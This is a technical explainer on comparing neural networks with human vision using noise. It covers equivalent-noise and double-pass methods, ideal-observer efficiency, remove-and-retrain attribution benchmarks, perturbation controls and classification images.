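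If each of the two thresholds is uncertain by 16%, as after 600 trials, then $k$ is $1 \pm 0.25$ and $N_{eq}$ is $2 \pm 0.7$. A straight line fits any two points, so testing for linearity requires at least three noise levels, some well below $N_{eq}$ and some well above. On logarithmic axes, the curve is flat until it bends upwards around $N = N_{eq}$, where the threshold energy is twice its noise-free value.

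The method assumes that the observer responds in proportion to contrast. Baldwin, Baker and Hess (2016), in *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?*, tested this assumption with five people, who detected patches of coarse and fine stripes. People are less sensitive to fine stripes, and earlier equivalent-noise studies put this down partly to greater internal noise. Baldwin and colleagues also measured how well the same people noticed an increase in the contrast of an already visible patch. Taken together, the two sets of thresholds pointed to a change in gain control, a process that divides a response by the overall level of activity. A common formula for it is

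$$f(c) = \frac{c^p}{z + c^q}$$

where $c$ is contrast. Raising the constant $z$ weakens the response to faint patterns a great deal and to strong ones very little. This moves the threshold curve up and to the right, and *What Is the Primary Cause of Individual Differences in Contrast Sensitivity?* demonstrates that more internal noise moves it in the same way. The curve alone cannot tell which of the two has changed.

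Researchers also disagree about whether to use white noise. Baldwin and colleagues avoid it because components that the detecting mechanism does not pick up may still suppress it through gain control. They randomly vary the contrast of the target pattern instead. *To characterize contrast detection, noise should be extended, not localized* counters that this suppression seems weak and does not affect thresholds in strong noise.

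### The double-pass method

A more direct way to measure internal noise is to show the observer the same noisy stimuli twice. The external noise is identical on both passes, so any change in the answers must come from inside the observer.

Suppose each answer depends on whether an internal score is above or below a cut-off. External noise contributes a variance $\sigma_E^2$ to the score, which repeats exactly on the second pass, and internal noise contributes $\sigma_I^2$, which does not. The scores on the two passes then have a correlation of

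$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_I^2}$$

If the stimuli are evenly balanced between the two answers and the observer has no bias, the proportion of repeated trials that get the same answer twice is

$$P_{\text{agree}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

An observer with no internal noise always gives the same response when an identical trial is repeated. Agreement between the two responses falls to 67% when internal and external noise have equal standard deviations, and to 56% when the internal noise is twice as large. Van Boxtel and Lu repeated 200 of their walker-or-runner trials and estimated a ratio of internal to external noise of about two. With 200 repeats from a single person, an agreement of 56% has a standard error of 3.5 points, which corresponds to ratios from about 1.5 to 3.2. Averaging over people narrows this range, and *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?*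 cites a precision of 10 to 20% for the method, depending on the number of trials and observers.

Agreement has to be interpreted together with accuracy, because an observer that gets 95% of trials right in a two-alternative task must agree with itself on at least 90% of trials, however noisy it is. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* therefore uses the proportion correct and the proportion of agreement together to solve for both d′ and the internal noise. Agreement also has to be corrected for bias, since an observer that says "yes" at random on 90% of trials will agree with itself on 82% of trials.

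The double-pass and equivalent-noise methods can give different results for the same observer because some internal noise grows with the noise in the stimulus. In an equivalent-noise plot, this internal noise raises thresholds most when stimulus noise is high, so it looks like inefficient use of the stimulus information. The double-pass method measures it as internal noise, as *Internal noise measures in coarse and fine motion direction discrimination tasks* illustrates.

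Self-agreement also limits how well any model can predict a person's answers. If a person gives the same answer on a proportion $x$ of repeated trials, the best possible agreement between a model and that person lies between $x$ and $(1+\sqrt{2x-1})/2$, according to *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*. For a self-agreement of 70%, the ceiling is between 70% and 82%, so a network that matches the person on 75% of trials may be predicting them almost as well as any model could.

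### Internal noise in a network that never varies

A typical trained network always gives the same image the same score, so its internal noise is zero by the double-pass measure. The equivalent-noise method can still produce a positive $N_{eq}$ for a deterministic network, so $N_{eq}$ cannot measure random variation in such a network. Some networks do have internal noise. The simulated neurons that Nie and colleagues used respond with random variation, and *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) examines noise added to activations to imitate analogue hardware.

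A badly placed cut-off can make a detector appear to have internal noise when it has none. Suppose a detector with no internal noise computes a score equal to the signal's contrast plus external noise of variance $N$, and answers "yes" whenever the score exceeds $\sqrt{2}$. Half of the images contain a signal, and the criterion is 75% correct. Without external noise, the detector catches only signals stronger than $\sqrt{2}$, so its threshold energy is 2. At $N = 4$ the threshold energy is about 7.3. The line through these two points gives an $N_{eq}$ of about 1.5. The ideal slope for this criterion is 1.82 and the fitted slope is 1.32, which implies an efficiency of 138%. Efficiency can't exceed 100%, so the straight-line model must be wrong for this detector. In a two-alternative forced choice, the bias disappears and the noise-free threshold falls to zero.

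Variation in the stimuli can have a similar effect. If a network must detect a walker against backgrounds that change from clip to clip, its score varies with the background. $N$ includes only the noise the experimenter added, so the analysis attributes the variation from the backgrounds to $N_{eq}$. Using the same background on every trial should remove this contribution.

*How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes* (White and Burge, 2025) used the double-pass method to separate the effects of stimulus variability and internal noise, which occur together in people. Three people judged which of two patches from natural scenes was nearer, in two experiments of 5,000 trials that each person completed twice. The more the depth varied within the patches, the larger the share of the performance limit that came from the stimuli rather than internal noise. A deterministic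 network has no internal noise, so the stimuli account for the whole limit. White and Burge also found that the stimuli influenced different people in very similar ways. Comparing separately trained copies of a network in the same way would show how similarly they respond to individual stimuli.

Fixed distortion inside the network can also raise its noise-free threshold. Many units output zero until their input passes some level. A faint signal may leave all the relevant units at zero, so the network gives the same score with and without it and can only guess. Adding a little external noise can then help, because it sometimes pushes the input past that level. This effect, called stochastic resonance, also occurs in people. The equation $E = k(N+N_{eq})$ cannot produce it, since thresholds in that equation only ever rise with noise. If a network's threshold dips when the experimenter first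 adds noise, distortion is a more likely cause than anything resembling internal noise. (Distorting only the final score makes no difference in a two-alternative forced choice, provided that larger scores stay larger.)

For a deterministic network, $N_{eq}$ is best read as the amount of external noise that would impair performance as much as the network's own limitations do. Changing the cut-off, fixing the backgrounds and looking for a dip can help identify those limitations.

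### How close networks and people come to the ideal

In *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity*, Reith and Wandell (2019) compared the convolutional network ResNet-18 with an ideal observer that knew the signal exactly. They simulated a camera sensor that caught an average of about 300 photons per pixel, with Poisson noise, the random variation in that count. For each pattern and contrast, they trained the network on 300,000 noisy images to report whether the pattern was present. They then found the contrast at which d′ reached 1.5. They gave the same task to a linear support vector machine, a simpler classifier that learns one weight per pixel.

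Sensitivity here is the inverse of the contrast at threshold. The table gives the network's sensitivity as a percentage of the ideal observer's, along with the efficiency this implies, which is roughly the square of that ratio.

| Pattern | ResNet-18 sensitivity | Linear classifier sensitivity | ResNet-18 efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine-wave gratings | 97 | 37 | 94 |
| Faces | 94 | about 33 | 89 |
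| Repeating textures | 82 | 36 | 67 |
| Irregular textures | about 33 | about 33 | about 11 |
| Grating with its pixels scrambled | 30 | about 38 | 9 |

The network was also close to ideal for disks of all sizes, and for a small striped patch that could appear in any of 16 places. The figures for irregular patterns are rough, because Reith and Wandell give the shortfall as a factor of 2.5, 3 and 5 in different parts of their paper.

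Scrambling a grating moves its pixels to new positions, but the new arrangement is the same on every trial, so the pattern is still a known signal with the same energy. The ideal observer adds up evidence from each pixel separately, so it does equally well in any order. The linear classifier learns the new order. But ResNet-18 lost 70% of its sensitivity relative to the ideal on the scrambled grating. Reith and Wandell connect this loss with the network's small repeated filters, which suit repeating patterns.

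Reith and Wandell trained a new network for each pattern and contrast, so their results show what this design learns under this training and would not necessarily hold for a network trained once on photographs and then frozen. Training also affects efficiency. ResNet-18 needed at least 100,000 samples to approach the ideal on gratings. Two older networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, reached only about half the ideal sensitivity for faces, but Reith and Wandell had to lower the learning rates for these two networks to make training work, and they say further tuning might help.

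In *Approximating the Ideal Observer and Hotelling Observer for binary signal detection tasks*, Zhou, Li and Anastasio (2019) trained convolutional networks to approximate the ideal observer, because the likelihood ratio is hard to calculate for realistic medical images. They began with a case where the ideal observer can be computed exactly, detecting a faint blob in Laplacian noise, which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise. A network with three convolutional layers reached an efficiency of 99.14%. Efficiency was 94.64% with randomly varying backgrounds and 95.14% when the signal was random as well, both relative to a numerical approximation of the ideal observer. The test sets had only 200 images of each kind, so these efficiencies are not precise to two decimal places.

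People do much worse on some seemingly easy tasks. Tjan and colleagues showed two practised observers a wedge, a cone, a cylinder or a pyramid in pixel noise, each from one of eight familiar viewpoints. Average efficiency was 3.3% for shaded objects, 2.7% for line drawings, 4.5% for large silhouettes and 7.8% for small ones. Efficiency stayed almost as low after the equivalent-noise analysis factored out internal noise, so internal noise did not explain these low values.

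Part of the explanation is that the ideal observer used information about exactly which pixels the object would occupy, and people ignored it. When Tjan and colleagues let small silhouettes appear in any of 1,000 positions, the ideal observer's threshold energy doubled while people's stayed the same, so human efficiency doubled. The line drawings produced the ideal observer's lowest thresholds but also the lowest human efficiency, so people must have left much of the information in the inner contours unused.

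These human and network figures come from different tasks, so 99% against 5% does not show that networks see better than people. People also use one visual system for every task, whereas each of these networks was trained only for the task it was tested on.

### Why efficiency does not name a representation

Two observers can have the same efficiency but use different information. If one uses only the left half of a symmetrical signal and another uses only the right half, each has an efficiency of 50%, although they have no pixel in common. Reith and Wandell found a real case of this kind. ResNet-18 and the linear classifier were about equally sensitive to irregular textures, although ResNet-18 is a deep network built from small repeated filters and the classifier computes a single weighted sum over the whole image.

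Observers that use different methods can both be highly efficient. The ideal observer in the object experiment adds up the likelihoods of all eight views of each object. Tjan and colleagues simulated an observer that used only the best-matching view, and it was 95% efficient. A measured efficiency of 95% would therefore not be enough to tell whether an observer combines views or relies on the best one, and distinguishing the two by overall performance would require very precise threshold measurements.

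Efficiency is better at ruling out representations, because an observer cannot do better than its representation allows. In the Laplacian noise that Zhou and colleagues used, the best linear observer would pick the image with the blob from a pair 83.1% of the time, and their network would do so 89.0% of the time. Converting these percentages to d′ shows that the linear observer is about 61% as efficient as the network, so the network cannot be computing a weighted sum of pixels. A constrained ideal observer extends this argument to other candidate representations, such as stored flat views, by giving the highest efficiency each one permits.

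## Separating lost information from unfamiliar input

The ideal observer in a noise experiment knows the exact statistics of the noise, but most image classifiers are trained on clean photographs, so noise of any strength is new to them. When such a network's accuracy falls, the noise may have hidden the cue it uses, or the cue may still be there but the image is too unlike the training images for the network to use it. With any kind of perturbation, it is impossible to tell from accuracy alone which explanation is correct.

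Unfamiliar input can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. ResNet-50 scored 76.68% on the intact photographs and 0.5% on the altered ones. They then trained new copies from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these copies averaged 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held enough information to recognise most of the objects.

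These three scores split the fall in accuracy into two parts:

$$A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{tested}} = (A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{retrained}}) + (A_{\text{retrained}} - A_{\text{tested}})$$

Here 76.2 points divide into 13.2 and 63.0. The 13.2 points are a fair estimate of the accuracy lost because information is missing from the image, provided that the retrained network learns to use all the information that remains. The other 63.0 points may have causes besides unfamiliarity. Suppose a network recognises objects by colour alone, and the experimenter converts the images to greyscale. A new network trained on greyscale images might learn to use shape and do nearly as well as the original did on colour images. The last term would then be large, even though the original network failed because the greyscale images lacked the only cue it used.

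### Early tests with noise

The 2017 experiments in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* show how easily a noise test can confuse lost information with unfamiliar input. Moderate noise roughly halved VGG-16's accuracy and reduced GoogLeNet's from 81.70% to 34.02% and AlexNet's from 70.00% to 19.29%, while human accuracy fell by only about five points. These networks date from the first half of the 2010s, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

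The same experiments measured how evenly each observer spread its answers over the 16 categories, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers that went to category $i$. Equal use of all categories gives 4 bits, and a single repeated answer gives 0. AlexNet and GoogLeNet came close to 0 in strong noise, where both kept answering "bottle". An observer with no information might sensibly guess whichever category was most common in training. But the networks' favourite answers did not match the training frequencies, and they usually changed from one network or type of distortion to another. This suggests that the noise was pushing the networks towards particular answers, as well as hiding the objects.

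### What training on noise changed

If a network fails on distorted images because they are unfamiliar, training on them should help. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on one kind of distortion. Each copy consistently beat people on the distortion it had trained on, so the images held enough information to classify them, and the architecture could extract it.

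These gains hardly carried over to other noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. A network trained on either one scored close to the 6.25% expected from guessing when tested on the other. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on eight kinds of distortion at once, leaving out one of these two noises. These networks scored only 11 to 14% on the missing noise, while a network trained specifically on it scored above 70%. A network can therefore fail on a noise that its design can handle, even after training on many other distortions.

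Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, found more transfer. They mixed photographs with pixel noise, which varies independently from pixel to pixel, or with phase-scrambled noise, which has the same balance of coarse and fine detail as a natural image. The table gives the weight of the photograph in the mixture at which accuracy reached 50%, so a lower number is better.

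| Observer | Pixel noise | Phase-scrambled noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Eight standard networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People did worse in phase-scrambled noise, while seven of the eight networks did worse in pixel noise. After Jang and colleagues trained VGG-19 on both kinds of noise along with clean images, it outperformed all 20 people in both conditions and, like them, did better in pixel noise. The original ordering was therefore not a fixed property of the architecture. It may still have reflected a reliance on fine detail in the standard networks, because noise training changed the features as well as making the input familiar. Jang and colleagues compared the weights before and after this training and found changes in layers 2 to 17 of the 19, but almost none in the first layer or the last two.

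VGG-19 trained on Gaussian pixel noise also coped well with salt-and-pepper noise, which seems to contradict the 2018 result. Among other differences between the studies, Jang and colleagues started from a network already trained on clean photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues added their uniform noise only after removing colour and cutting contrast to 30%. One proposal, that training transfers between noises with similar amounts of fine detail, would not explain the 2018 failure, because both noises in that study vary independently from pixel to pixel.

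Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, came closer to separating familiarity with noise from knowledge of the objects obscured by it. They first trained six convolutional networks and 20 people on the same 800 noisy images. The networks' thresholds began much higher than people's and ended about the same. In a second experiment, they trained networks and people on noisy images of either animals or inanimate objects, then tested them on both.

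The standard networks improved greatly on the group they had been trained on and moderately on the other group. Seeing noisy teapots cannot teach a network what a noisy bison looks like, so the moderate gain is good evidence that part of the original failure came from the noise itself. People improved only on the group they had practised, though this contrast was statistically clear only for those who practised on animals. Networks first trained on moderate noise until they matched people's starting level also improved mainly on the group they were then trained on.

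Jang and Tong next restricted which layers of VGG-19 could change. When only layers 1 to 4 could learn, the benefit was mostly general. When only layers 13 to 19 could learn, it was mostly specific to the trained group. Training on Gaussian noise also helped the networks with several other types of noise, but it helped little with blur.

Experimenters can use this design for other perturbations by adapting a network to perturbed inputs from half of the categories and testing it on the other half. Improvement on the untrained half suggests that the network's errors came from unfamiliar input, but doesn't prove it, because the early layers may have learned to extract a new cue that works for every category.

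### Testing, adapting or retraining

An experimenter who suspects that perturbed inputs are unfamiliar to the network can keep the network unchanged, adapt it to the perturbation, or train a new one, depending on the question they want to answer.

| Procedure | Question it answers | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test the network as it is | Does this network still work on the altered input? | It may fail only because the input is unfamiliar |
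| Adapt it to the altered input | Can it recover with small changes to what it already computes? | The changes may give it new features |
| Retrain from scratch | Does the altered input hold enough information for a network of this design? | The new network may use a different cue |

Only the first procedure directly tests the representation in use. Training favours features that reduce the error on the training data, so removing a cue from that data changes which features the network learns. In the basketball experiment, for example, success with silhouettes did not mean that the full-appearance networks used body shape or movement.

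A failure after retraining is more informative. If several new networks of the same design cannot learn the task from the altered images, and there is no sign that the training went wrong, the original network probably could not have solved the task from the remaining information either.

Adaptation falls between the two, and its meaning depends on how much of the network can change. The layer-freezing results show that the kind of improvement can depend on which layers are frozen. Adapted networks also need to be tested on ordinary input, because a network that can no longer do the original task is a poor guide to how it used to do it. When Jang and colleagues trained VGG-19 at a single noise level, its accuracy on clean images dropped, but training on a mix of clean and noisy images avoided this.

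### The remove-and-retrain benchmark

The best-known use of retraining as a control is remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues designed to evaluate attribution methods. These methods score each pixel by how much it contributed to a network's answer. A drop in accuracy after deleting the highest-scoring pixels doesn't by itself show that the scores are right, because accuracy may fall whichever pixels are deleted.

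ROAR therefore deletes the top-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks on the result, and measures how much accuracy drops. Hooker and colleagues deleted 10% to 90% of the pixels in three image datasets and trained five networks for each condition. They compared the attribution methods with a random ranking and a simple edge detector, neither of which depends on the network. Three popular methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, did much better.

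The main objection to ROAR is that it measures a retrained network, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge is not the one the attribution method was meant to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about one particular model.

Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data shows how far apart the two can be. They generated examples with 16 features:

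$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

The label depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so the other 12 features carry no information about the label by themselves. The disturbance $\eta$ affects all 16 features and is about ten times as strong as the signal, while $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is small independent noise. Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative features first. Their original linear model soon became less accurate, but retrained models stayed accurate until they started removing the informative features. They took this as evidence that testing without retraining gives the wrong answer.

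The original model was using those 12 features, however. With enough data, its weights are proportional to

$$\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{d}\,\frac{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{a}}{|\mathbf{d}|^2 + 1/100}$$

The second term is generally nonzero for all 16 features. The model uses the 12 uninformative ones to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the informative ones. Deleting those 12 leaves much of the disturbance in place, so the early decline reflects the model's real dependence on them. A retrained model avoids the problem by learning to cancel the disturbance with the four informative features alone. ROAR therefore correctly identifies which features carry information about the label, but it doesn't show that the original model also depended on the other 12.

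Another objection is that the deleted pixels themselves leave a clue. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and an attribution method correctly marks the object. Deleting those pixels leaves a blank patch on the left or the right, and a new network can learn to read the answer from the patch. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, write the class information in the altered image as

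$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, $C$ is the class, $M$ is the mask of deleted pixels, and $I$ is the information that one quantity gives about another. The experimenter wants the first term on the right. If a flat colour makes the deleted pixels easy to spot, the last term is zero and all the class information in the mask counts as well. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network that had the full images. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) raises the same problem.

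To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues filled each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They ranked eight attribution methods with and without retraining. When a flat colour filled the deleted pixels, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.15 if the most important pixels were deleted first and 0.09 if the least important were. With the new filling, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.94. They concluded that retraining is unnecessary if the replacement is good enough. The high correlations mean that the two procedures rank the methods similarly, but they don't establish that the rankings are right.

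*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives some reason to doubt the rankings. Processing attribution maps in ways that could not add any information about the network often improved their ROAR scores. The paper traces this effect to an advantage for blurry masks, which also appears with Rong and colleagues' filling.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, note that ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels first and leaves in those with strongly negative scores, which count against the network's answer. A new network can still learn a great deal about the class from these negative-scoring pixels. They prefer to keep the top-scoring pixels, delete the rest and see how well a network can still learn. Hooker and colleagues had tried a version of this and found that it barely separated the methods they compared.

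### Practical controls

To study the representation a network is using, it is usually better to leave the network unchanged and compare the perturbation with a control that alters the input by the same amount but leaves the cue intact. For example, to test whether a network needs wheels to recognise a car, an experimenter could place grey patches over the wheels in one set of images and over equally large areas of road or bodywork in another. If accuracy is 90% on intact images, 40% with the wheels covered and 70% in the control, then about 30 of the 50 lost points are specific to the wheels. If accuracy in the control is also 40%, the test provides no evidence that wheels matter.

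Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found a case close to that second outcome. They blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs, and ResNet-50's predictions changed rapidly even when they blacked out the least important patches first. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the object.

Two perturbations are hard to match exactly. Even if they alter the same number of pixels or have the same average squared change, one can be more unfamiliar to a network than the other. The standard networks that Jang and colleagues tested needed a stronger signal in pixel noise than in phase-scrambled noise, so mixing in the same proportion of noise would not have made the two conditions equally hard. It is safer to use several controls and a range of strengths, and to avoid strengths at which the control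 alone brings accuracy close to chance.

The filler that replaces removed content needs its own check. Jain and colleagues used eight filler colours with LIME, an attribution method that covers parts of an image and records how the network's output changes. For ResNet-50, the regions LIME picked out agreed across colours only slightly more than randomly chosen regions would. An effect that persists whether the filler is black, the average colour, blur or interpolation is much less likely to come from the filler.

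Some networks, such as vision transformers, need no filler because they divide an image into patches and process them as a set, so the experimenter can leave some patches out. When Jain and colleagues did this, most of the transformer's predictions stayed the same, and its mistakes were still related to the object. Retraining with half of the patches missing helped ResNet-50 considerably but made little difference to the transformer.

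The distribution of wrong answers can also reveal an artefact. When half of each image was blacked out at random, ResNet-50 often answered "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". The first two resemble a grid of black squares, which suggests that the network was classifying the mask. If it had only lost a cue, we would expect it to confuse categories that share the remaining cues, such as two breeds of dog. Wrong answers concentrated in a few unrelated categories are therefore a strong sign that the input was unfamiliar to the network, although a wide spread of answers does not rule this out.

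When accuracy collapses, freezing the network's layers and training a new classifier on their activations can help locate the failure. Jang and colleagues trained a classifier for each layer on activations from clean images and tested it on perturbed ones, which shows whether the information survives in its usual form. Training the classifier on perturbed images as well shows whether the information survives in any form the classifier can use. Cai and colleagues evaluate attributions with a similar procedure that retrains only the network's last layer. Their procedure uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, and is about 100 times as fast as full retraining.

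Suppose a network scores 20% on perturbed images, a fresh readout from its second-to-last layer scores 65%, and a network retrained from scratch scores 70%. Most of the usable information reached that layer, but the original last layer could not use it in its altered form. If the fresh readout also scores 20%, then either the frozen layers never extracted the remaining cue or the unfamiliar input disrupted them. If a readout works on matched control images but fails when the cue is removed, that suggests the missing cue caused the failure. A successful readout shows only that the information can be decoded from that layer.

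## Finding the features a network uses from its responses to random noise

Every test so far works only if the experimenter has already thought of roughly the right cue. Van Dijk and de Croon's original list, for example, did not include the dark lower edge that MonoDepth depended on. With random noise, the experimenter can search without a list. They show the network many random patterns, store each pattern with the network's answer, and then look for what the patterns that produced the same answer have in common.

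### Classification images

Suppose a network must report whether a faint bar is present, and the images contain nothing but noise. On some trials the noise is slightly brighter where the bar would be, which can tip the network towards "yes". A single trial can't show which parts of the image matter, but the average noise over all the "yes" trials minus the average over all the "no" trials should be brighter where brightness makes a "yes" more likely, and close to zero where it has no effect. This map is called a classification image. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, credit Ahumada with introducing the method to visual psychophysics in 1996. Neurophysiologists use a very similar method when they average the stimuli that made a neuron fire.

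Most experiments also show one of two signals on each trial. The formula that Borji and Lin give is then equivalent to

$$\mathbf{c} = \sum_{s=1}^{2}\left(\bar{\mathbf{n}}_{s,2} - \bar{\mathbf{n}}_{s,1}\right)$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{n}}_{s,r}$ is the average noise on trials with signal $s$ and answer $r$. The averages include only the noise, so the signals themselves can't leak into the map. Averaging the four groups separately also gives the errors, which may be rare, as much weight as the correct answers.

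Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018) used the method to test whether networks fill in the missing edges of a Kanizsa figure. In this figure, black shapes at the four corners make people see a square whose edges are not there, and turning the shapes makes the square look fat or thin. A network might tell fat from thin by filling in the edges or just by using the orientation of the shapes, and we can't tell which from its accuracy alone. If it fills in the edges, noise in the gaps between the shapes should affect its answers and show up in the map; otherwise, the map should be blank there.

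### Why the map recovers a linear template

A linear observer compares a weighted sum of the pixels with a cut-off, and its list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ is its template. Any noise pattern $\mathbf{n}$ can be split into a part that lies along the template and a remainder $\mathbf{r}$ at right angles to it:

$$\mathbf{n} = u\,\frac{\mathbf{w}}{|\mathbf{w}|} + \mathbf{r}$$

The remainder adds nothing to the observer's total, so the answer depends only on $u$. In white Gaussian noise, $u$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are also independent, so sorting the trials by answer leaves the average of $\mathbf{r}$ at zero in every group. Each average is therefore a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$, and so is the map. If there is no signal and the cut-off splits the answers evenly, the map is

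$$\mathbf{c} = 2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma\,\frac{\mathbf{w}}{|\mathbf{w}|} \approx 1.60\,\sigma\,\frac{\mathbf{w}}{|\mathbf{w}|}$$

If an image has four pixels, the template is (1, 0, −1, 0) and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the template's length is √2. The map is therefore 1.60/√2 times the template, or about (1.13, 0, −1.13, 0). The template (2, 0, −2, 0) would give the same map, because the method recovers the relative weights but not their overall size.

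The method requires $u$ and $\mathbf{r}$ to be independent. If the noise in pixels 1 and 2 has a correlation of 0.5, the same observer gives a map of (1.13, 0.56, −1.13, 0), and pixel 2 appears to matter although the observer ignores it. Clipping strong noise to the valid pixel range also violates this assumption, though usually less severely.

The number of trials needed follows from the same formula. With $N$ trials split evenly between two answers, each pixel of the map has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. If the template spreads its weight equally over $d$ pixels, each pixel's expected value is $1.60\,\sigma/\sqrt{d}$ in size. For that value to be five times its standard error, the experiment needs about 39 trials per pixel, which means 31,000 trials for an image of 28 × 28 pixels and about two million for a greyscale image of 224 × 224. Internal noise increases the number of trials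 needed. A person whose internal noise is twice the external noise, as van Boxtel and Lu estimated for their walker-or-runner task, would need five times as many trials as an observer with none, such as a deterministic network. These extra trials are one reason to randomise 13 joints instead of thousands of pixels in experiments with people.

### When the average is blank

Now suppose the observer answers "yes" when pixels 1 and 3 differ by a large amount, whichever is brighter. Reversing the sign of every pixel in a noise pattern does not change the observer's answer. Each pattern is as likely as its reverse, so the "yes" patterns and the "no" patterns both average to zero. The classification image is blank, although the observer's answers depend entirely on two of the four pixels.

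The dependence is still present in how the pixels vary together. With unit noise and a cut-off of 0.95, which splits the answers evenly, the two groups of trials look like this:

| Answer | Average of pixels 1 and 3 | Variance of each | Covariance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 and 0 | 1.43 | −0.43 |
| No | 0 and 0 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The two pixels tend to have opposite signs on "yes" trials and the same sign on "no" trials. Subtracting the "no" covariance matrix from the "yes" covariance matrix leaves 0.86 in each pixel's variance, −0.86 in their covariance, and zeros everywhere else. The direction in which this difference is largest (its leading eigenvector) is (1, 0, −1, 0), so the second-order analysis recovers the template except for its sign.

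It also provides a check on the first-order map. A linear observer with a centred cut-off produces no difference in covariance, and one with an off-centre cut-off produces a difference only along the template already found from the average. Any other pattern means that a single template does not completely describe the observer. A blank result at both orders does not prove that the observer ignores the noise. For example, an observer that answers according to whether the product of three pixels is positive produces no difference in either the averages or the covariances.

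The number of quantities the covariance method must estimate grows quickly with the size of the input. A covariance matrix has 91 distinct entries for 13 joints, 307,720 for 28 × 28 pixels, and more than a billion for 224 × 224 pixels. Borji and Lin define the method for networks but leave its use to later work. The method is important because trained networks contain many units whose features a plain average would miss. For example, the motion-energy model from the action-recognition experiment is designed to respond to movement whether the moving object is lighter or darker than its surroundings.

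### Maps of trained networks

Borji and Lin computed classification images for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. One network distinguished only 1 from 7, and another only 5 from 6. With about 10 million trials, the classification images highlighted the regions that distinguish the digits. Those from pure noise were fainter than those from noise with a digit mixed in at 30%, but similar in form. This similarity is mildly reassuring because pure noise is very unlike the training images, although a mixture containing 70% noise is also unlike them.

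They also fed a million noise images to a small convolutional network that classified the ten digits with 99.2% accuracy on ordinary test images. For each digit from 0 to 7, the average of the noise images that the network classified as that digit was easy to recognise as the digit. The network classified most of the noise images as 8.

To test how much information the maps contained, Borji and Lin used them as templates, assigning each real test digit to the map that gave the largest product with it. The table gives the resulting accuracy; guessing would give 10%. Logistic regression is a linear classifier, so its weights can serve as a reference.

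| Templates | Accuracy on test digits |
|---|---|
| Noise maps from the convolutional network | 25.8 |
| Noise maps from logistic regression | 47.6 |
| Average image of each digit | 63.1 |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 83.8 |

In Borji and Lin's comparison, the logistic-regression maps do not look like digits, yet they classify digits almost twice as well as the convolutional network's maps, which do. Resemblance to a digit is therefore a poor guide to how much of the classifier a map has captured. This casts doubt on Borji and Lin's suggestion, based on that resemblance, that convolutional networks may extract features in the way that human vision does. The logistic-regression maps still do much worse than the weights. One likely reason is that the answer depends on the highest of ten scores, whereas the derivation above covers a single score and a cut-off.

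A better test of a map would be how well it predicts the network's own answers to new noise. As trials accumulate, the map's accuracy approaches 100% for a linear observer with two possible answers but stays at 50% for the observer that ignores the sign of the difference.

The method did worse on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a million noise images produced maps that did not resemble the categories and correctly classified only 23.7% of the test photographs. Using the average training image of each category as its template raised this only to 28.7%, so part of the problem is using a single template per category. Borji and Lin point out that objects in photographs, unlike digits, are not centred and aligned. If a network can recognise a bird anywhere in the frame, the average will blur the bird across all those positions.

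On ImageNet the maps were close to useless. The maps from ResNet-152 gave 0.18% correct, compared with 0.1% for guessing, and the network assigned no noise patterns to 564 of the 1,000 categories. GoogLeNet put all one million patterns into a single category, leaving no other categories to compare. Borji and Lin used noise images of 32 × 32 pixels on networks trained at 224 × 224, and expect better results at the proper size. But AlexNet and GoogLeNet also kept giving a single answer in the earlier noise tests.

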